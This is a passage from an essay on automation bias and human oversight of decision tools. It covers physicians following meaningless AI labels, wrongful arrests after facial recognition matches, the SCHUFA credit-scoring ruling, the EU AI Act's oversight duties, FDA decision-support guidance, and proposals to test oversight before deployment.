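That confidence is useful when the person is right, but these participants were usually wrong. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions significantly improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Some of the reduction in over-reliance from cognitive forcing may therefore come with an increase in under-reliance. This trade-off is most worthwhile where the doctor is nearly as good as the tool, or where following a wrong recommendation does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

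Requiring doctors to give a first answer before they see the advice also adds time to every case. A hospital could limit the extra time by requiring this only for serious decisions, such as starting chemotherapy, and letting doctors see advice on routine matters immediately.

### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors correct an initial mistake about a tool once they see what happens to their patients. They ran two experiments with 223 doctors recruited online. The doctors treated 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned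 whether the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both. They rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Only these 105 of the 223 physicians rated its reliability, so the finding that doctors still considered the AI reliable does not cover the rest.

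The physicians' own decisions made the labels look more accurate than they were. Because they gave the drug more often to patients labelled highly sensitive, about 19 of those 30 patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30. Comparing those totals would seem to confirm the AI's prediction. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

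Physicians did not have this excuse in the second experiment, because the drug did nothing. About 21 patients in each group, or 70%, recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the highly sensitive group and 47.2 for the others, although both ratings should have been zero. The ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70 in both experiments, which suggests that many physicians reported how often treated patients recovered and forgot to subtract how often untreated ones did.

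Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same mistake among members of the public, using labels that they did not explicitly describe as coming from an AI. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's point about Qazi's trial that wrong information from any source can mislead people. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable at first, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and medical training teaches doctors to respect established classifications. Continuing to follow it after 60 outcomes is harder to defend.

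Physicians who rated the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more. A similar gap between trust and behavior appears in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper describes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which dermatologists relied little on AI overall, and more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice. Accepting wrong advice is therefore not inevitable when clinicians work in their own specialty.

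Doctors would probably learn more slowly from real patients than they did in the experiment, because recovery can take months, other treatments make it harder to tell what caused it, and a doctor who follows a label closely sees few patients who could show that it is wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 highly sensitive patients untreated, too few to estimate how many would have recovered without treatment. Vinas and colleagues suspect that physicians would have paid more attention to the outcomes if the instructions had described the AI as experimental, but they did not test this.

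## Facial recognition matches treated as identifications

Police use facial recognition software to identify people in photographs, often stills from security cameras. Police policies commonly call a match an investigative lead and forbid officers to arrest anyone based on it alone. Detectives can use a lead to decide whom to look at first, but proof has to come from a later test. The label protects people only if detectives carry out that test and its result doesn't depend on the match.

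### What a search returns

The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners in a case against Detroit, explains how a search works. An officer uploads a picture, called the probe image. The software converts the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of faces in a database, and typically lists the closest ones in order, with a score for each. The first person listed is the one in the database whose photo is most similar to the probe image, but the database may not include the culprit.

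In a large database, the most similar face can easily belong to someone other than the culprit. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to get a high score. A database of 250,000 mug shots, about the size of the one in St. Louis, would contain two or three such people, and a state database of 10 million driving licences would contain about 100. If the culprit also has a licence and scores just as highly, the detective has 101 candidates. Narrowing 10 million people to 101 greatly helps an investigation, but each candidate still has only a 1% chance of being the culprit.

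The ranking should make the first few candidates more likely to be the right person, though less so if the probe image is dark or blurred. Candidates high on the list may also get less scrutiny than they need. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation of police practice, cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners using a similar list were more likely to declare a false match when the print appeared near the top.

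### From a blurred still to an arrest

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, this was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false facial recognition match. Much of what follows comes from his side of the lawsuit, which the city settled without admitting liability.

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security video was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera. A detective sent a still to the Michigan State Police, who searched a database that included driving licence photos. An examiner looked through hundreds of candidates and picked Williams, whose face she thought matched the thief's in details such as lip thickness.

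The photo she picked came from an expired licence. According to the complaint, the search had not matched the thief to Williams's current licence photo. This was a reason to doubt the match, though not proof that it was wrong, since people's looks change.

In July 2019, the police showed six photos, including one of Williams, to a security consultant for the store. She had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and Detective Donald Bussa asked for an arrest warrant. The complaint alleges that he mentioned the facial recognition match but left out its weaknesses, and did not disclose that the consultant had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate approved the warrant. Officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his family, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

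Three people had thus reviewed the case against Williams after the search, but none of them had evidence that was independent of it:

| Reviewer | Evidence | Independent of the match? |
|---|---|---|
| State police examiner | The still and the search results | No |
| Security consultant | The still and six photos, including one of the man the search had found | No |
| Magistrate | The detective's account of the match and the line-up | No |

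The police should have caught the error between the search and the line-up, when they had a name and several months to investigate it. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, according to the complaint, and Bussa did not look into his whereabouts. Bussa also believed that the thief had probably stolen from other shops, and the police had a number plate from those thefts that was not connected to Williams. His whereabouts and the number plate were both independent of his face, so either could have contradicted the match.

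### Why the line-up was not an independent test

In an ordinary line-up, the police place a suspect among "fillers", people they know to be innocent. There is no particular reason for a suspect traced through a number plate to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. But a facial recognition search selects people because they resemble the culprit, so a witness who then says "that looks like him" confirms only the resemblance the software had already measured.

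In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* (2023), written for Williams's lawyers, the psychologist Margaret Kovera notes that the police had not used the software to find the fillers, so the fillers looked less like the thief than Williams did. She also cites an experiment in which people compared a live person with ten photos. When one of the photos showed that person, 66.9% of participants chose it, and when none did, 37.8% still chose somebody.

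These figures give a rough idea of how much a line-up built around a match can prove. If wrong choices were spread evenly over ten photos, participants would pick any particular innocent person 3.8% of the time and a guilty suspect about 18 times as often, so being picked would be strong evidence of guilt. But if one innocent person looked so much like the culprit that he attracted all the wrong choices, participants would pick him 37.8% of the time and a guilty suspect less than twice as often.

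If a suspect has a 5% chance of being guilty before the line-up, a witness's pick raises that chance to 48% in the first situation but only to about 9% in the second. Most line-ups would probably fall between the two, because witnesses who choose wrongly may not all pick the lookalike.

Kovera found other faults that made the line-up suggestive. The consultant knew that facial recognition had produced a suspect, and Bussa, who knew which photo showed Williams, was in the room. The consultant kept the still in view and took seven minutes to choose, although accurate witnesses usually recognise a face within seconds. In a staged crime that Kovera describes, 78% of witnesses picked an innocent person when the instructions implied the culprit was present, compared with 33% when the instructions were neutral.

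Better procedure can remove such hints, but the suspect will still look just as much like the culprit. Using a different photo of the same suspect wouldn't help either. According to the complaint, the line-up already used Williams's current licence photo, not the expired one that the search had matched.

### The rules in the settlement

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, White (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The court can enforce them until June 2028.

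Every report of a match must state that it "IS NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". The settlement backs up this label with restrictions on what detectives may do next:

- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that reliable evidence other than the match suggests the suspect committed the crime.
- A match and a line-up identification together are not enough for an arrest or a warrant request. Detectives need further independent evidence, and two commanding officers must approve.
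- Only an eyewitness may view a line-up. The officer who runs it must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the search.
- Examiners must disclose the quality of the probe image, the date of the matched photo, and how many other photos of the same person the database contains.

The first rule addresses the main problem, because it requires the independent check before a witness can make the match look stronger. The last rule would have drawn attention to Williams's expired licence. Another rule would have prevented the search, because it limits facial recognition to certain violent crimes and home invasions, and Williams was accused of shoplifting.

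Detroit police told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that after the arrest the department wrote a facial recognition policy requiring three independent sign-offs. Under the current rules, two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead. But all three look at the same two faces. Suppose each would accept a convincing lookalike half the time. All three would accept him one time in eight if their mistakes were unrelated, but it could be close to one time in two if the same resemblance misleads them all.

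The settlement also requires the department to audit the arrests and warrants that followed its facial recognition leads from February 2017 to August 2023. The auditors must record whether independent evidence supported each one. The audit would show how often detectives in one city skipped corroboration, as far as the files record it.

### Departments that skipped corroboration

The Washington Post tried to find out how often US police treat facial recognition matches as identifications. It found 75 departments that used the software, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to judge. Of the remaining 23, 15 departments in 12 states had arrested people after a software match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this broke the department's own rules.

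The 65% figure is the share of departments with usable records that had made at least one arrest without corroborating the match, not the share of arrests. A department with one such arrest among hundreds would count the same as one that never corroborated a match. The 23 departments may also be unusual, because few departments keep such records and some would not share them. Even so, the finding suggests that the problem is not limited to a few careless detectives.

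The reporters counted eight wrongful arrests, including that of Christopher Gatlin, whom police accused of assaulting a security guard in the St. Louis area. Under the city's policy, facial recognition results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision. Detectives nevertheless put Gatlin in a photo line-up and showed it to the guard, who had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. The guard first pointed to another man, then settled on Gatlin after a detective urged him to imagine the men in a stocking cap. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

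Police can also keep believing a match after they find evidence against it. Officers in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. Even a correct match can lead to a wrongful arrest. In Miami, the software correctly recognised Jason Vernau in a bank's video, but the bank had sent the police the wrong clip, and he was there to cash a legitimate cheque. Checking the time of the transaction would have revealed the mistake.

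### Lawsuits and a ruling in 2026

By September 2026, the number of known wrongful arrests had risen to at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports her count alongside a new lawsuit by Angela Lipps. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant for Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, over a series of bank thefts. She spent more than five months in custody before prosecutors dismissed the charges.

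According to the lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Of all the cases, this comes closest to an experiment, because two departments had the same output and acted differently. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo's policy forbids officers to rely on a match alone. A "lead only" rule can therefore work where officers follow it, though a single comparison can't show whether the rule or more cautious detectives made the difference.

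Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger showed a driving licence with his photo and a different name. The officer phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that they could check his fingerprints. Fingerprints are a good independent test of identity, but Killinger was already in handcuffs before police checked them. An arrest harms an innocent person even if a test clears him the same day, whereas a patient wrongly flagged for cancer can take the definitive test before treatment begins.

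Robert Dillon filed a wrongful arrest suit in Florida in June. He claims that an officer treated one name on a list of possible matches as a near-certain identification, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where the crime took place, and witnesses had reportedly described the suspect as a regular customer.

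These are claims in lawsuits, and the police may dispute them. In November, however, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a similar case to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports his view that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which can protect officials from paying damages. The judge applied the ordinary limits on arrest and did not need a special law on human oversight of AI.

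The detective worked in Florence, Kentucky, where the complaint says department policy already treated matches only as leads. The Washington Post had found four uncorroborated arrests there. It also quoted the local prosecutor, who defended officers' use of "common sense and available methods". The ACLU of Maryland argues in a letter that warnings to treat matches only as leads are ineffective without clearer instructions, because police had received such warnings in most of the known wrongful arrests.

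### Solved crimes and the missing denominator

Police credit facial recognition with solving many difficult cases. After the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, federal investigators used it alongside phone location data and social media posts in an investigation that produced more than 1,200 convictions. In New Orleans, a private camera network that sends officers live alerts about wanted people has contributed to dozens of arrests since 2023, according to The Marshall Project (2025). The software is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos.

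Some defenders of facial recognition blame the police instead, as Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* does in response to the Post's findings. An arrest does require a human decision. But seven of the eight people in the Post's count were Black, and federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. Biometric Update notes that the most accurate algorithms now show very small differences. Fewer false matches would give police fewer chances to act on one, although officers might also check a more accurate system less.

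A stronger argument for the police is that 16 known errors may be very few compared with the number of searches. Clearview AI, one supplier, has told investors that 3,100 departments use its software. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be one in 625 if matches have led to 10,000 arrests, or one in 62,500 if they have led to a million. Nobody knows the number of arrests, and 16 is a minimum, because police rarely disclose that they used the software.

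The number of searches would not be enough to measure over-reliance, because it does not show how many wrong matches police rejected. When a detective checks an alibi and drops a false lead, the public hears nothing about it. Detroit's police must report each week how many searches they ran and how many produced a lead, but they do not have to report how many leads pointed to the wrong person.

Without those figures, nobody can say how often the "lead only" label fails, or whether facial recognition causes more wrongful arrests than it prevents. Police also make mistakes without the technology, and mistaken witness identifications have contributed to 986 American exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total. The known cases do show that the label is not enough by itself, since officers in several departments made arrests despite having it.

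They also support requiring independent evidence before a line-up. Such a rule would hardly have hindered the Capitol cases, where investigators had plenty of other evidence, and it could have prevented the arrests of Williams and Gatlin. But it could block a case when the match is right and detectives can find no other evidence. One of the four people whom Florence police arrested without corroboration pleaded guilty to theft and might have gone free under a strict rule.

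## Laws that turn on whether a tool only supports a decision

The "lead only" label on a facial recognition match is usually a police department's own policy. Some laws also distinguish between tools that support a decision and tools that make one. A company whose product only supports decisions may avoid a ban, an approval process or a duty to explain how the product works. The EU's Court of Justice, the EU's AI Act and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each set a different boundary between supporting a decision and making one.

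### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other firms how creditworthy people are. Its software compares a person with others who have similar characteristics and calculates a score, such as the probability that the person will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions.

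Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

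On SCHUFA's account, Article 22 would rarely apply to credit scores, because SCHUFA made no decision and a bank could have an employee sign each refusal. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this. It found that the score met all three conditions of Article 22:

- **A decision.** The concept is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
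- **Solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
- **A significant effect.** The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

A score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court examined whether the score was produced automatically, rather than whether the bank handled the application automatically. The score therefore still counts as a decision when a bank employee signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score.

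The judges also wanted to close a gap that would have let companies avoid Article 22 by having one firm produce the score and another act on it. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the score, and the bank generally could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment did not ban credit scoring, because the exceptions still apply. According to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*, the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which was to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. That court had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

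### How strongly a lender relies on a score

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The court gave no figure for how much reliance on a score is too much. How often a lender's decisions match the scores is imperfect evidence of reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may have copied the scores, or they may have read the applicants' bank statements and reached the same conclusions independently.

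A better measure would compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off, whose finances should be nearly the same. If the bank refuses 95% of those just below and 20% of those just above, the decisions clearly depend on the score. If the two rates are close, staff are probably using other evidence.

Someone subject to an automated decision under the contract or consent exception has the right to obtain human intervention, to give their side and to contest the result. The reviewer may also defer to the score. But someone like OQ can bring evidence the software did not have, such as proof that a recorded debt was not hers, so reviewing a contested case is more likely to reveal an error than routinely signing off on decisions. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight focuses too much on the professional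 who uses a system, and that it matters more whether the person being judged can understand and question the judgment.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I.

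Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must make it possible for those people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and interpret its output correctly;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much;
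- disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

A system that only gives advice is not exempt from Article 14. The article's passage on automation bias specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. But awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy. Skitka's training on it reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A regulator could read the word "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring overseers to catch errors, but the article sets no minimum detection rate.

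For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the article requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities where this would be disproportionate. Like Detroit's three sign-offs, the rule relies on people comparing the same two faces.

The Act does distinguish support from decisions in defining which Annex III systems are high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the outcome. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals. Credit scoring is profiling, as the CJEU noted, so a company in SCHUFA's position could not avoid the high-risk duties by calling its score preparatory.

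None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, postponed them. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
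| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission had proposed that the duties start only once certain conditions were met, but legislators chose fixed dates. They also rejected a proposal to move medical devices to a different part of Annex I, so AI in medical devices will have to meet the high-risk requirements as well as ordinary device law.

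### US guidance on clinical decision support

The FDA regulates medical devices, and many of them need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must:

- not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors;
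- display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines;
- support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease;
- enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, with the intention that they will not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) used automation bias to interpret the criterion on recommendations. The agency wrote that people are more likely to accept wrong advice when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, or when they must act urgently. It concluded that software with a specific diagnostic or treatment output directs a professional's judgment instead of supporting it. It treated a risk score for a specific disease as such an output, so a tool like QCancer would have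 counted as a device. Software for time-critical decisions also failed the criterion.

Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) noted that the exclusions for specific outputs and time-critical use were new and seemed to bring more software under the device rules. Critics, including the current chairman of the US Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added unnecessary conditions with arguably no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

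The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also note that the agency did not seek public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that gives a single specific output still fails the criterion on recommendations. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would still regulate the same software if it predicted the risk for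 the next 24 hours.

The guidance does not define "clinically appropriate", and a developer will usually think its own recommendation is the appropriate one. The phrase also fits risk scores poorly. A doctor who sees a 4% risk of heart disease may have several reasonable responses, and the number does not show which is best.

The FDA no longer treats urgency as a reason for software to fail the criterion on recommendations. It still considers urgency when judging whether a professional could review the basis for the advice, as agency officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. An alarm for stroke or sepsis therefore still counts as a device.

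The FDA's revised guidance still defines automation bias, but it drops the earlier claim that a single answer makes the bias more likely than a list does. The evidence for that claim is mixed. The flight-simulator literature suggests that automation failures do more harm once a machine selects an action, but the radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues did worst with a ranked list. The FDA had reason to doubt the claim, but it gives no evidence that professionals can catch a wrong recommendation when the software offers only one.

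### One cancer score under three laws

Suppose a company sells a hospital the cancer predictor from the invented clinic, and the hospital uses it to choose which patients get the definitive test.

Under the GDPR, the result depends on what the doctors do. If they refer 500 of the 8,930 unflagged patients for a test, the other 94% go untested. This alone does not show that the score determines who gets tested, because doctors might have tested few of these patients without it. But if patients just below the threshold get far fewer tests than patients just above it, the hospital is drawing strongly on the score. A missed test can delay a cancer diagnosis, so the effect on the patient is probably significant too.

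The score would then have to fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22, which are narrower for health data than for a typical loan. The hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards in both cases. A contract with the patient would not be enough.

If the hospital runs the model itself, it could argue that its case differs from SCHUFA's, because it could explain both the score and the decision. Part of the court's reasoning depended on a separate company being involved. However, DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner likened AI systems that help prepare decisions to credit agencies.

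The AI Act's requirements depend on the type of product. The predictor helps doctors diagnose a disease, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) notes that the Act classifies diagnostic AI as high-risk. Article 14 would therefore apply from August 2028, whether the doctors followed every score or ignored most of them.

Whether the FDA treats software as a medical device depends on what goes into the software and what the doctor can learn about its advice. Ordinary blood test results count as medical information, but a model that also analysed scans would be a device. Predicting a patient's risk of cancer over several years resembles the heart-risk example, so the agency might choose not to enforce the device rules. The company would still have to explain how the model works.

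One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding this can be. Software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The use is not urgent, and doctors have time to study the basis for the advice. The software is still a device because the company does not adequately disclose what information the software uses, what the training and validation data consisted of, or which variables influenced a recommendation.

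The hospital could instead test everyone and use the score only to set the order. The table compares the two uses.

| Law | What matters most | Selecting patients for tests | Ordering tests for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | How strongly the hospital relies on the score | A decision if doctors rarely depart from the score | A decision if the delay is significant |
| EU AI Act | The type of product | High-risk | Probably high-risk |
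| FDA guidance | The inputs, the output and the explanation given to the doctor | Possibly no enforcement, if the company explains the score well | Outside this exemption if no professional sees the score |

It is unclear whether the delay from ordering patients is significant under the GDPR, because an unflagged patient waits only 2.7 weeks longer on average than in random order, but 25 weeks longer than a flagged patient. The FDA result is also odd. Booking software that acts on the score without showing it to anyone cannot use the exemption, because it gives no recommendation to a professional, even though ordering leaves fewer cancers undiagnosed than selection does.

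Of the three, only the GDPR test depends directly on how people use the score. The FDA's guidance concerns whether a doctor could review the basis for the advice. A company can supply a good explanation without changing how often doctors check. Chatbot users, for example, often did not open the sources.

### Oversight as a justification for flawed tools

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies on how governments should use algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people often cannot do the job these policies give them, because they follow incorrect advice and override correct advice.

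He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency is considering fraud-detection software that wrongly flags one in ten honest claimants. The agency might never let such software stop payments automatically, but the software may seem safe enough to buy if a caseworker has to approve each decision. If the caseworkers then reject only a fifth of the false flags, 8% of honest claimants would still lose their payments.

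Green wrote before the SCHUFA judgment, which made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who follows the score. The judgment does not help if an official departs from the score fairly often but in the wrong cases. Article 14 does not fully address Green's criticism either, because people can have the training and authority to override a system and still fail to notice its errors.

His claim about legitimacy is harder to prove than his claim about human performance, because a review of policies cannot show how many tools governments would have rejected without the promise of human oversight. People also catch some errors, as the police in West Fargo and the most experienced aneurysm readers did. These examples are a reason to find out where oversight works, but they do not justify assuming that it will.

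### Blame on the nearest person

A human overseer can also protect the organisations behind a tool from blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame, even after having little control over what happened.

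One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the controls had sent the command to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel was misleading.

Hospitals could create the same problem. NICE already leaves responsibility with the GP, who may not know that a cancer tool missed an uncoded symptom. Gitau describes responsibility for harm from AI-assisted diagnosis as unresolved. A court could blame the doctor who accepted the advice, the developer whose model was overconfident or the hospital that introduced it without safeguards. Pathologists who hand over routine work may also lose the skill to judge the model's output, so the doctor who is blamed for an error could become less able to prevent it.

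Users should still bear some of the blame. Skitka's students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy, and a doctor who ignores an obvious contradiction has done something wrong. A fairer rule would make people responsible for errors they had the information, time and authority to catch. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act go some way towards this by putting duties on providers and deployers. A hospital that gives a doctor two minutes per patient should not be able to treat the doctor's signature as proof of proper oversight.

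### Testing oversight before deployment

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would be able to review that evidence before the agency adopts the tool. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of on the people harmed by the tool's errors.

The hospital with the cancer predictor could run such a test before using it on patients. Suppose 20 doctors each review a different set of 100 past patients with low scores, and five patients in each set turned out to have cancer. The doctors order tests for 60 of the 100 patients with cancer and for 38 of the 1,900 without it. They catch 60% of the model's misses, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The true margin is wider because each doctor tends to make similar errors.

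Cancer is much rarer among the real unflagged patients, so the hospital has to recalculate. At the same rates, the doctors would find 12 of the 20 missed cancers and order about 178 tests for people without cancer. That is roughly 16 tests for each cancer found, fewer than the 33 referrals per cancer that NICE's threshold implies, so the check is worth having. If the doctors caught only 10% of the missed cancers, they would need about 90 tests to find each one, and the hospital could not reasonably call them a safeguard.

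A second group of doctors should review the same patients without seeing the scores. If they caught 80% of the cancers, the low scores would be making doctors less careful. The hospital could then try hiding the score until the doctor had examined the patient, and repeat the test to see whether that worked, since the remedies for chatbot errors had mixed results.

A test like this will probably make oversight look better than it is. Doctors who know that researchers are watching may take more care, and cancer is easier to keep in mind when it affects one patient in 20 than one in 450. Skills can also decline after the test, and the developer may update the model. The hospital should therefore repeat the test after each major update and during ordinary work, much like the "reliance drills" that Bengio and colleagues describe.

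Cost is another objection, especially for small hospitals. The provider could run the main test once for all its customers, and each hospital could run a smaller one to check that it gets similar results with its own staff and workload. The FDA already says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether professionals can review the basis for a recommendation. Such a test could also include wrong recommendations to measure how many the professionals catch. The MASAI trial shows that researchers can test radiologists and software together on a large scale.

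Passing a test could give a flawed tool undeserved legitimacy, just as Green fears a promise of oversight could. The risk is smaller if the organisation sets the pass mark in advance and publishes the result, because then the tool can fail. If doctors cannot catch the predictor's misses even after changing how they work, the hospital can still use it to decide who is tested first, provided it has the capacity to test everyone. Without that capacity, the predictor affects who is tested at all, and the hospital should not rely on doctors' oversight to make that selection safe.
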